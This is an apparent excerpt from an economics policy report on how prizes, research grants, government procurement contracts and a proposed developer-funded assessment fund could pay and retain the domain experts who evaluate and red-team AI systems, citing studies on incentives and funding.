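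On average, a prize covered about a third of the price of one machine of the winning type, and in 1848 the manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses. But a winner could advertise the Society's approval and sell more machines.

Brunt and colleagues compared years with larger and smaller awards for the same kind of machine. Doubling the total prize money brought 7% more entrants, and each extra medal brought 12% more. When they separated the number of money prizes from their average value, they found that doubling the number brought 23% more entrants, while raising the value brought slightly fewer. Inventors seem to have cared more about winning something than about how much they won.

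The evidence that prizes led to more inventions is weaker. Over the whole century, the prizes had no significant effect on the number of patents. Brunt and colleagues put more weight on the years from 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule and so could not simply reward fields that were already doing well. In those years, doubling the prize money raised the number of patents by less than 1%, and an extra medal raised it by 8%. The medal's effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for prize money. Some inventors may also have delayed their patents until their type of machine was eligible for a prize.

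If the estimates from Victorian farm machinery prizes applied to Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers would have attracted about a fifth more entrants for the same budget by offering a thousand prizes of $500 instead of spending half the money on 50 large ones. Writing exam questions is very different from building farm machinery, but a future organiser could test the idea at no extra cost.

The Society's medals were valuable because it tested the machines thoroughly. Its engineers ran reapers through real harvests and measured how hard horses had to pull each plough. In 1877, no sheaf-binding machine worked well enough, so the judges withheld the gold medal for a year. The Society's prize money averaged about £146 per show, while its 1878 trials cost about £2,000. If a sponsor copied only the medals and gave judges five minutes for each entry, the medals would probably soon lose their prestige.

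Prizes may also fail to attract the people with the most valuable work to sell. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to give prizes for patented inventions. In *Prestige and Profit*, the economic historian Zorina Khan found that inventors with marketable ideas usually patented them and ignored the prizes. Experts who are good at finding failures in models have a similar choice, because AI developers will pay them by the hour.

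### How many contestants to admit

Humanity's Last Exam let anyone enter, which isn't always wise. Each extra contestant lowers everyone else's chance of winning and so gives them less reason to try hard. But an extra contestant may also find an unusually good solution.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a programming contest website. TopCoder divided the hundreds of entrants in each event into groups of up to 20, who had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems and competed mainly within their group. Group sizes varied, partly because some people who signed up did not appear, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller groups working on the same problem, 9,661 times across 645 problems.

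| Effect of one more contestant on the score | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Problems from one field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems that combine several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283 points, so going from 15 contestants to 20 would lower it by about 8%. The best score hardly changed overall, but it was higher in larger groups for problems that combined several fields, where it was harder to predict which approach would work.

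These results support open contests for finding new kinds of attack, where only the best entry matters, but not for routine grading, where every grader has to take care. Humanity's Last Exam falls between the two because its organisers wanted original questions but needed 2,500 good ones, so any loss of effort among ordinary contributors would have hurt them. Nearly all the TopCoder groups had 15 to 20 members, though, so the study can't show what happens in groups of a thousand.

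### Who can afford to compete

A prize sponsor pays only the winners, but everyone who competes has costs. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million X-Prize for private spaceflight. Companies and wealthy backers can absorb such losses. An expert living on her own earnings can't afford to enter many contests in which 96% of good entries win nothing.

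Prizes therefore work best with people who already have a salary. A professor or doctor can write a question in the evening because a university or hospital pays them for their day job. This makes a prize a cheap way to get a few hours from a great many experts, including some whom no recruiter would have found. If universities and hospitals employed fewer experts, the same prize would attract fewer good entries and would not replace the lost salaries. Paying 1,000 experts $90 an hour for six hours a week would cost $28 million a year, 56 times the prize pool of Humanity's Last Exam.

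Contests could do more for the supply of experts if they were run like TopCoder's. TopCoder held algorithm contests roughly every week, which kept its members in practice, and only about a third offered cash. Members also competed for a public rating, which companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to obtain. A regular contest in spotting planted errors in medical or legal answers could give young doctors and lawyers practice and proof of their skill for fairly little prize money. But programmers wanted a TopCoder rating partly because it could lead to a job, and a rating in error-spotting would be worth much less to a young lawyer if law firms had stopped hiring.

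## The Alignment Project: paying experts by grant

Unlike prizes, which suit people who already have a salary, grants can pay one. One of the largest grant programmes related to AI oversight is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched in July 2025. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and on keeping them under human control. The project has paid economists, physicists and statisticians to work on AI, but it doesn't fund training, and most of its awards are too short to sustain a career.

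### From 800 applications to 60 awards

The project began with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. The money comes from the British, Canadian and Australian governments, from charities, and from companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60. Awards range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

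The whole fund is worth about $36 million. Mercor paid its contractors that much every 16 days in the first half of 2026.

Applicants first filled in a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. The 101 shortlisted applicants then had about a month to improve their proposals with help from an AISI adviser, who did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions.

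UK AISI expected most projects to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. For projects it funds directly, it recommended four to six months but allowed exceptions. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German AI research centre, has a two-year award from the British government that pays five researchers full time. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the four Canadian awards are worth $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year.

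The programme's future is unclear. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it still expected to offer other academic grants. An economist who had spent the spring preparing to change fields would have had to wait or look for other funding.

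### Economists, physicists and few practitioners

Most of the outsiders in the published examples are theorists. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape people's behaviour, and will apply the same tools to AI systems. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist in Toronto, will test how AI systems learn using simulated particle-physics data, where the right answers are known. Bei Jiang, a statistician in Alberta, will estimate the rates of failures so rare that ordinary testing would miss them.

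Other awards went to people who already worked on AI. LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won one to design a safer kind of AI system. Three of the four Canadian awards went to researchers who already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. So only part of the £27 million pays people from outside AI. None of the projects that UK AISI and CIFAR describe is built around the judgement of practising doctors or lawyers.

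The outsiders keep practising their own skills. Jiang still does statistics when she studies AI failures, and she could later apply the same methods to floods or insurance claims. Her old field loses some of her time, but she stays a competent statistician. A year of full-time research on chatbots, by contrast, would take a physician away from the patients who keep her in practice.

The project may also help experts indirectly, by showing how to use them better. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks researchers to study the mistakes people make when they judge AI output. It asks whether to give more weight to more confident raters, and how auditors can stay alert when nearly everything they see is harmless. People who back up a very good automated checker face the same difficulty. The answers could make a small reserve of experts more effective, but wouldn't add anyone to it.

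### No money for training

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a grant can cover the salaries of everyone who works on the project, including part-time staff, and can pay individual consultants. It can't cover "training and development", because UK AISI expects teams to already have the skills they need. It can pay doctoral students for their work on the project, but it can't fund a full four-year PhD. Career changers can apply, but their chances are lower if they can't show successful work in the field.

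These rules make sense for a funder that wants results within a year. They also mean that the Alignment Project pays existing experts but does little to produce new ones. Like AI developers who hire physicians by the hour, it depends on training that someone else has paid for.

The payment terms are also fairly strict. UK AISI normally pays monthly for work already done, after the team has reported on its milestones. A large university can easily pay its staff while it waits for the money, but a small charity may struggle to. UK AISI may also ask for some of the money back if a team doesn't finish and has no valid reason. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends.

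Grants give experts more independence than the hourly market does. Grantees can put a named award on their CV, and they own any intellectual property they produce, though funders may restrict publication. OpenAI promises in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution won't influence the selection and will only pay for more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. However, UK AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. Developers that help pay for a programme could therefore gain some influence over it, even if none of them has used that influence.

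### Grants for evaluation

Other funders have offered grants specifically for evaluation. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better tests of what AI systems can do. It expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million per project, over six months to two years. The grants could fund tests of dangerous capabilities, research on how to interpret test results, or ways for outsiders to examine models without creating security risks.

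This kind of grant can pay domain experts quite directly. Coefficient Giving wanted tasks that would take world-class experts days to complete, and it encouraged teams to compare models with professionals and novices. Suppose a team writes 50 tasks and asks three professionals to attempt each one, at 16 hours per attempt. At $90 an hour, the professionals would cost $216,000, more than the smallest grant. But they would be hired by the hour, so their work would be no more secure than that of Mercor's contractors.

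Such grants can produce useful work. The same funder's 2023 call for proposals paid for LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The British and American governments used both to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. But tests go out of date quickly. By early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, so evaluators needed a new test and probably a new grant to pay for it.

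Smaller programmes vary in how much they support researchers financially. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security. The AI Safety Fund gave 11 recipients a total of more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, a team at the California Institute of Technology, is working on detecting protein-based biological threats, so its grant supports biologists working in their own field. By contrast, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own model-training service, which don't provide researchers with an income.

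### Longer grants and riskier research

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two funders of American biomedical research to study whether the length and strictness of funding change what scientists do. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, chooses scientists rather than projects and appoints them for five years at a time. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get time and money to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, usually pays for a project specified in advance over three to five years, and researchers with few results at the end may not get a renewal.

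The study compared how output changed for 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s and for 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The researchers gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes group.

The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after allowing for the papers' age.

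The flops make the result more convincing. If Howard Hughes had just picked scientists who were about to do well, they should have had fewer flops. It seems more likely that the scientists took bigger risks. But Howard Hughes also gave them a lot of money, so some of the effect may come from the amount rather than the terms. The scientists were also all exceptional, and an average researcher might use the same freedom less well.

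The Alignment Project's grants are shorter and stricter than the NIH grants in this comparison, and even more so than the Howard Hughes appointments. That could be a mistake for red-teaming, where someone may spend months on a new kind of attack that turns out not to work. It matters much less for grading answers against a rubric, where graders aren't supposed to experiment.

The length of a grant also matters for keeping experts in practice. A five-year grant could pay for one day of a physician's week and leave the other four for patients. If she costs her hospital $300,000 a year, which is a rough guess, that day would cost $60,000 a year, or $300,000 over five years. A fund the size of the Alignment Project could support about 120 physicians on these terms. Nobody seems to have funded AI oversight this way.

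### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the project needs researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) suggests that such people are expensive to attract. Myers compared the topics of targeted NIH calls for proposals with scientists' earlier work, and looked at who applied and how much money was on offer. He then estimated how much extra funding it would take to attract someone whose work was further from the topic.

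Myers found that it took a lot of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. Scientists have equipment, staff, contacts and half-finished papers in their current area, and they lose some of this when they move. But the scientists who pursued these targeted grants also tended to be more productive, which may make up for the additional cost.

If the same is true of AI oversight, a grant programme will mostly attract people who were already close to the subject. The Canadian awards fit this pattern, though four are too few to prove anything. A funder would probably have to pay much more per person to attract virologists than computer scientists. It could reduce the cost by asking virologists for a few hours a week rather than a new research programme, because they could then keep their laboratories running.

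Myers studied academic scientists choosing between research topics. There is no comparable estimate for practising lawyers, who would have to give up clients rather than unfinished experiments.

### Doubling the budget when supply is slow

Even a generous funder may have trouble buying more expert work. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on salaries, so if the number of scientists can't rise quickly, much of any extra money will raise the pay of existing ones. He compared survey data on the pay of American scientists and engineers with changes in federal research spending, and found that pay rose significantly when spending rose, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the spending bought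 could be 30% to 50% too high.

For example, suppose a country spends $10 million a year on grants of $100,000 each to 100 specialists. The budget then doubles, but training takes so long that the number of specialists can rise by only 10% in the short run. The last column shows the case where the number has risen by 60% after ten years.

| | Before | Soon after doubling | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
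| Budget | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Specialists | 100 | 110 | 160 |
| Pay per specialist | $100,000 | $181,818 | $125,000 |
| Extra money that buys more work, at the old rate of pay | – | $1 million | $6 million |
| Extra money that becomes higher pay | – | $9 million | $4 million |

In the short run, 90% of the new money goes to higher pay. The country gets ten more specialists for an extra $10 million, or $1 million each. A minister who judged the programme by its spending would think oversight had doubled, when it had risen by a tenth.

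The example leaves out several things that would soften the result. Specialists could work longer hours, and if each of the 110 worked 10% more, total work would rise by 21%. Some of the new money could also pay for computers or assistants.

The example also assumes that these grants are the specialists' only source of income. A small fund can easily double its workforce by hiring people from other employers at close to the going rate. The Alignment Project is tiny compared with the economics profession, so it has probably had no effect on economists' salaries. But the people it hires are no longer doing their previous work. Hiring them may be enough to cover a one-year shortage of oversight, but it only moves a shortage of specialists to the employers they left.

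Higher pay can still be useful if it persuades students to enter the field or existing experts to stay. Suppose AI had cut demand elsewhere for the 100 specialists, and 30 of them would have quit without the increase. The extra $10 million would then have left the field with 40 more specialists than it would otherwise have had, at $250,000 each. Goolsbee's argument is therefore weaker when a profession is shrinking, which is the situation that would justify special funding.

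### Young researchers after the NIH boom

Higher pay can attract students only if they expect it to last. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines a funding increase that didn't last. The NIH budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, and universities hired more researchers and built more laboratories. Then the budget stopped growing, and inflation began to reduce its value.

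The new laboratories still needed money, so more people competed for it. The success rate of applications for NIH research grants fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. This was hardest on young researchers, who had shorter track records and no existing grant to renew. Many had begun their training during the boom and finished it after grants had become harder to get.

The study describes one episode and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the young researchers' trouble came from the budget. The number of people with biomedical doctorates had been growing for years, and scientists had been getting their first grants later and later since well before the boom. Still, the mechanism is plausible. In the example above, if the budget fell back to $10 million after ten years, there would be enough money for only 100 of the 160 specialists at the original rate, and the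 newest 60 would probably be cut first.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend that agencies judge grants partly by how they affect researchers' skills and careers, and so give more support to young researchers. They also prefer steady growth in funding to sudden increases. For AI oversight, $2 million a year for ten years might well produce more experts than $20 million in a single year.

### Paying for proposals, or for people in training

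One weakness of using grants to pay for checking is that the money goes to people who write convincing proposals, and they may not be good at finding errors. A physician who is good at noticing wrong doses may be bad at describing a research plan. The Alignment Project accepts papers, code and experiments as results, and UK AISI checks the final report against what the team agreed to do. A team could meet these requirements without helping anyone catch more errors.

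This criticism is mostly right when a funder knows what it wants checked. Such a funder would do better to pay by the hour or buy a specified evaluation by contract. But competing for a grant wastes less work than competing for a prize. Most of the Alignment Project's unsuccessful applicants lost the time it took to write a form of about 1,200 words, whereas most people who wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam had finished the work before they learned that they would get nothing.

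Training is a harder case for the critics. A junior doctor who spends a year on the wards produces nothing that a prize could reward. Her skill may prove valuable ten years later, when she notices that a model has recommended a lethal dose. She can't live on the promise of a reward for that, and a hospital can't borrow against it, so someone has to fund her training before anyone knows how good she will be.

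Some evidence suggests that money makes more difference soon after the doctorate. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 to compare scientists who won funding with similar ones who just missed it. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to one additional paper over five years, an increase of 7%. Established scientists who lost out often found money elsewhere. A companion study of fellowships for recent doctoral graduates also found a gain of about one paper, but this was an increase of 20%, and a fellowship costs far less. Papers are a poor measure of the ability to catch errors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

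This defence applies to grants for training, which the Alignment Project's rules exclude. A funder that did pay for training would still need to check whether the trainees had learned anything, which it could do by testing them at the start and end on AI answers with planted errors. One person's score is too noisy to be much use, but with 200 answers per test, the average change in d′ squared among 40 trainees would have a standard error of about 0.18. That is just small enough to detect a change as large as the loss that Gan and Gan assume for one period without practice. The funder could then renew the programmes whose trainees improved, without making any one trainee's income depend on a single test.

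## Government contracts for AI evaluation: buying expert work by procurement

A government that knows what it wants checked can buy the work by contract instead of inviting researchers to propose projects. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have done this for AI evaluation since 2025. Their contracts can last longer than a typical project on Mercor and bring experts' findings to a regulator. But the sums are small, and the contracts mostly pay for tests and reports, so the supplier decides whether any experts stay in practice.

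### The European AI Office's €9 million tender

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The law allows it to evaluate these models, and the Commission can restrict a model's availability. In July 2025, the Office invited bids for outside help with this work. The Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the tender into six lots, five for particular risks and one for software to test AI agents.

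The values in the table come from SamuelK's *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025), a post by a consultant who helps organisations bid for EU contracts. The last column assumes that every lot runs for three years, that all the money goes on staff, and that a specialist costs €150,000 a year, including taxes, office space and management.

| Lot | Value | Value per year | Full-time posts |
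|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | €600,000 | 4.0 |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | €667,000 | 4.4 |
| Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million | €600,000 | 4.0 |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | €400,000 | 2.7 |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | €400,000 | 2.7 |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 | 2.4 |
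| Total | €9.08 million | €3.03 million | 20.2 |

The Romanian tender site licitatia.ro gives a slightly higher estimate of €9.33 million, which would pay for about half a post more. Computing costs, travel or a higher salary would reduce the number of posts.

About 20 posts is a modest addition to the Office's staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The European Commission (2026) expects to recruit about 40 more people to enforce the Act in 2027 if the budget allows. The tender matters more for the expertise it adds than for the number of people, since a cybersecurity specialist can't judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

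The work is broadly the same in each of the five risk lots. The contractor runs workshops to work out how a model could cause harm, builds tests that only the Commission can see, and brings existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure for assessing risk, briefs the Office regularly on new developments, and carries out red-teaming and other complex evaluations on request. Some of these evaluations are uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

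### Who won the European contracts

SamuelK complained that EU contracts for AI work usually go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork well but have little expertise in the subject. He advised that a bidder needs at least one significant past project, and an organisation with fewer than 15 people needs a partner. These requirements concern the organisation's record, which may be a poor guide to the skill of the people it assigns to the work.

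His complaint was only partly right. The chemical and biological lot went to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists five other organisations in the group, including SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare a code of practice for developers. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

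The €600,000 a year for chemical and biological risks would pay for four full-time people, but six organisations share it and have to cover four kinds of weapon. Most of the specialists must therefore be working on it part-time.

SecureBio will adapt its Virology Capabilities Test for the Commission, write new tests and compare models with human experts (SecureBio, 2026). It already had a contract with the US government for biological evaluations. The same few virologists may therefore be serving both buyers, so adding up the experts available to each government could count them twice.

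### American agreements with Scale AI and five other suppliers

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chose Scale AI, one of Mercor's rivals, as its first outside evaluator in early 2025. The two agreed to design tests together. Developers could then volunteer to have Scale AI test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government.

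Scale AI's announcement mentions no payment from the institute and presents the arrangement as a way for governments to avoid the cost of building their own testing facilities. Developers would presumably pay Scale AI for the tests, and the company would gain prestige from the government's approval. The arrangement is closer to a licence to sell a service than to a procurement contract, and it doesn't guarantee experts any work.

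The institute's agreements on chemical and biological testing did involve money. According to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), the institute chose five suppliers in August 2025, including Deloitte, SecureBio and the research organisation Battelle. The contracts are basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future government orders but don't oblige the government to place any. They run for a year, and NIST can extend them four times. Total orders can't exceed $3 million.

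Federal Compass' *Commerce Award* lists one order to SecureBio, for which the government committed $331,800 in October 2025. That would pay for about 3,700 hours of work at $90 an hour, or roughly two full-time people for a year, if SecureBio had no other costs. If NIST split the full $3 million evenly among five suppliers over five years, each would receive $120,000 a year, which might not pay for even one experienced scientist.

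### British contracts for outside specialists

The UK AI Security Institute also pays for outside work. It runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by Yoshua Bengio. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a notice from the institute's parent department, records a £720,000 contract with Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, for the 2025/2026 edition. The contract ran from June 2025 to March 2026. The department chose Mila without a competition. It wanted an organisation that could "source, onboard, contract, employ and pay" the specialists who would write the report.

 

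DSIT's description of the supplier's job also included hiring graphic designers and language reviewers. Mila's role was therefore a little like Mercor's, recruiting the experts and paying them on the buyer's behalf.

A second contract paid RAND Europe, a research organisation, £348,959 for six months' work on ways to monitor the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*. A third, worth about £64,000, paid for an outside review of the institute's methods for assessing risk, according to DSIT's *Justification*. Each of the three contracts covered a specific piece of work and ended soon after it was delivered.

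### The terms of the EU's scientific panel

The European Commission also has a panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to dangerous models and advise it on how to test them. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for people with a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of research on AI or its effects. Eligible specialties included chemical, biological or nuclear risks. Members serve renewable two-year terms.

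Membership is unpaid, although members have to attend meetings regularly, prepare for them and comment on documents. The Commission reimburses travel but pays members only when the AI Office requests a task and the panel's secretariat assigns them to write or contribute to the result. The regulation behind the panel provides for "adequate remuneration" for these tasks, but the call sets no rate and refers to the Commission's existing rules.

 

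Panel members also may not work for a company that provides AI models or have a contract with one. This protects their freedom to report bad news, but it can be expensive. An expert who gave up six hours a week of work for a developer at $90 an hour would lose about $28,000 a year, in return for an uncertain number of paid tasks. Like prizes, the panel best suits people who already have a salary.

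The rule is also hard to apply to experts who work by the hour. Candidates must declare their professional relationships from the past five years, but a contractor on a platform such as Mercor may not know which developer she worked for, or may have agreed not to disclose it.

The Commission keeps a reserve list of all the candidates who met the criteria but were not appointed, so that it can replace members it dismisses. It doesn't pay the people on this list. The list records who was qualified in 2025, so a virologist who stopped practising in 2026 would still be on it.

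### Specified and open contracts in the US Air Force

Governments also have to decide how precisely to describe what they want. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice in a US Air Force programme that pays small companies for research and development. In the programme's conventional competitions, the Air Force specifies the technology. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example of a call for a way to measure "the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018, the Air Force also began holding open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might use.

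The researchers compared companies that narrowly won a competition with companies that narrowly lost the same one. These companies should have been similar beforehand, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better companies are more likely to win.

Winning an open competition made companies more likely to attract venture capital, obtain patents and win later defence contracts outside the programme. Those later contracts suggest that the military was adopting their technology. Winning a conventional competition had none of these effects, but it made companies more likely to win further contracts within the programme.

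One explanation is that open competitions attract different companies. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the winners of open competitions were on average almost ten years younger than other applicants and about half the size. But Howell and colleagues also found that awards led to more innovation in conventional competitions whose topics were less specific. They conclude that letting companies suggest their own ideas helps, because a company may know of possibilities the buyer has never considered.

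This supports open contracts for red-teaming, where the buyer can't list the dangers it hasn't thought of. The EU's risk lots are partly open, since they name a risk but leave the contractor to work out how a model might cause it. But in routine evaluation, a regulator can't let each supplier choose what to measure, because to restrict a model it needs a test that it has applied to other models in the same way.

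The study also measured success by new technology and investment, which have little to do with keeping experts in practice. Repeat contracts for the same companies are a drawback if the government wants new ideas, but they might be the only reason a team of virologists stays together. A buyer that wants both new ideas and lasting teams could give existing teams steady work and reserve part of the budget for open competitions.

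### How steady and how fast the buyers are

Three years of funding is an advantage over a project that can end in an afternoon. SecureBio can hire a biologist for the EU work and expect to pay her until the contract ends. The American agreements offer much less security, because NIST can decide each year whether to extend them and needn't order anything in the meantime. RAND Europe's six months of funding is not much better than a long project on a training platform.

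A long contract also depends on a stable buyer. The American institute has had three names since April 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report that the government planned to move three of the institute's senior officials. The institute kept its plan to buy chemical and biological tests after the first change of name, but a supplier deciding whether to train a new toxicologist would reasonably wonder who will be buying in 2029.

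Procurement is often slow. The European tender opened in July 2025, and Technopolis began work in January 2026. The American institute announced its plans in April 2025 and placed its order with SecureBio almost six months later. Choosing the members of the EU's scientific panel took longer. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. By then, the rules for general-purpose models had been in force for ten months.

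The British infrastructure contract shows that this delay is avoidable. Contracts Finder (2026) records that bidding closed on 5 December 2025 and work was due to start on 5 January. The government could move quickly because it bought from a list of suppliers it had already set up. The American ordering agreements should speed up later orders in the same way, since the suppliers have already accepted the terms.

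An outdated specification is a bigger problem than a slow start. The European contracts run until about the end of 2028, but the Commission chose their six subjects in 2025. A biology test can become too easy for new models within a year or two, as parts of LAB-Bench did. The regular briefings and the evaluations on request let the AI Office make some adjustments. However, the budget is fixed, so evaluating an unexpected danger would take money from the work already planned.

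### Secrecy and legal powers

Some evaluations are too dangerous for an open contest like Humanity's Last Exam. A detailed question about making a virus more infectious could help an attacker, and its answer could help even more. A government can instead hire a few vetted suppliers and keep the tests private, which also stops developers from training their models on the questions. Members of the EU's panel have to sign a declaration of confidentiality and follow the Commission's rules on classified information.

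Secrecy can hurt experts' careers. Like contractors who train models by the hour, a virologist who spends three years on private tests may have little to show the next employer.

But her findings could have more effect than theirs. Under the EU contract, hers go to the office that enforces the AI Act, and the Commission can order changes. Because the regulator pays the contractor, the contractor also has less reason to be lenient with the developer.

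### Requiring suppliers to keep and train their staff

None of the six tasks in the EU notice is training, and a contractor could complete all of them by hiring specialists for a few days at a time. If the chemical and biological group spent half of its €600,000 a year on outside experts at €100 an hour, it would buy 3,000 hours, enough for 60 experts to work about an hour a week each. This may be a sensible way to get many opinions, but it would hardly affect whether any of the experts stayed in their profession.

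The Commission could instead write a contract that names the specialists, requires the supplier to employ them for all three years, and lets it replace them only with people of equal skill. The contract could also require each specialist to spend a day a week practising in a laboratory or hospital, and the supplier to take on a trainee. The table uses rough assumptions to estimate what these terms would add to a contract that now pays for four specialists.

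| Requirement | How the cost arises | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One day a week of practice | A fifth specialist at €150,000 makes up the lost time | €150,000 |
| Keeping the specialists | A bonus of €15,000 a year for each of the five | €75,000 |
| One trainee | €80,000, plus half a day a week of a specialist's time | €95,000 |
| A yearly test without AI | Two days for each specialist, plus €20,000 to prepare the cases | €27,000 |
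| Total | | €347,000 |

The price would rise by 58%, from €600,000 to €947,000 a year. The same increase across all five risk lots would cost about €4.6 million over three years. A hospital or laboratory that benefits from the specialists' weekly day of practice might pay for that day, which would reduce the increase to 33%.

The yearly test would catch a supplier that had assigned incompetent people, but it could not show that a team was slowly getting worse. With five specialists giving 200 answers each, the average change in d′ squared would have a standard error of about 0.5, which is more than the 0.37 loss that Gan and Gan assume for a period without practice. The Commission would therefore also have to check that the practice took place, for example by asking the laboratory to confirm the hours.

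These terms would have to apply to every bidder. If they were optional and price counted in the award, a company that hired experts by the day could offer the same tests for about a third less. Even compulsory terms would favour large organisations, because a small non-profit might need part of each year's fee in advance to compete. Without advance payment, the Commission could end up with well-trained staff at the usual consultancies and few new bidders.

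## The proposed AI Assessment Fund: making developers pay without choosing the assessor

When a government buys an evaluation by public tender, taxpayers pay to check a private company's product. The company could pay instead, but if it also chooses the assessor, the assessor has a reason to please it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this arrangement can make reports much more honest, and the fees that American drug companies pay show that industry money can support thousands of expert jobs. Such a fund is less likely to train new experts.

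### The proposal

Many organisations that assess AI models are small and depend on a few developers for their income. Their staff may own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later. Koivula and Tlaie compare these conflicts of interest with those of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. It earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

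Under the proposal, an independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, for example by asking for a record in red-teaming and good internal security. Assessors could work with one company only for a set period, and could report interference through a protected channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money.

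In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already proposed an organisation of developers and outside evaluators, partly because evaluators were too few and not independent enough. Koivula and Tlaie add a funding formula. Joining their fund would still be voluntary for companies, but a government could use the same formula to set a compulsory levy.

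### What 0.05% of capital spending would raise

Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year. That is similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

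Spending has grown a lot since then. The table applies the same rate to the 2026 spending plans that three companies announced in January and February of that year.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
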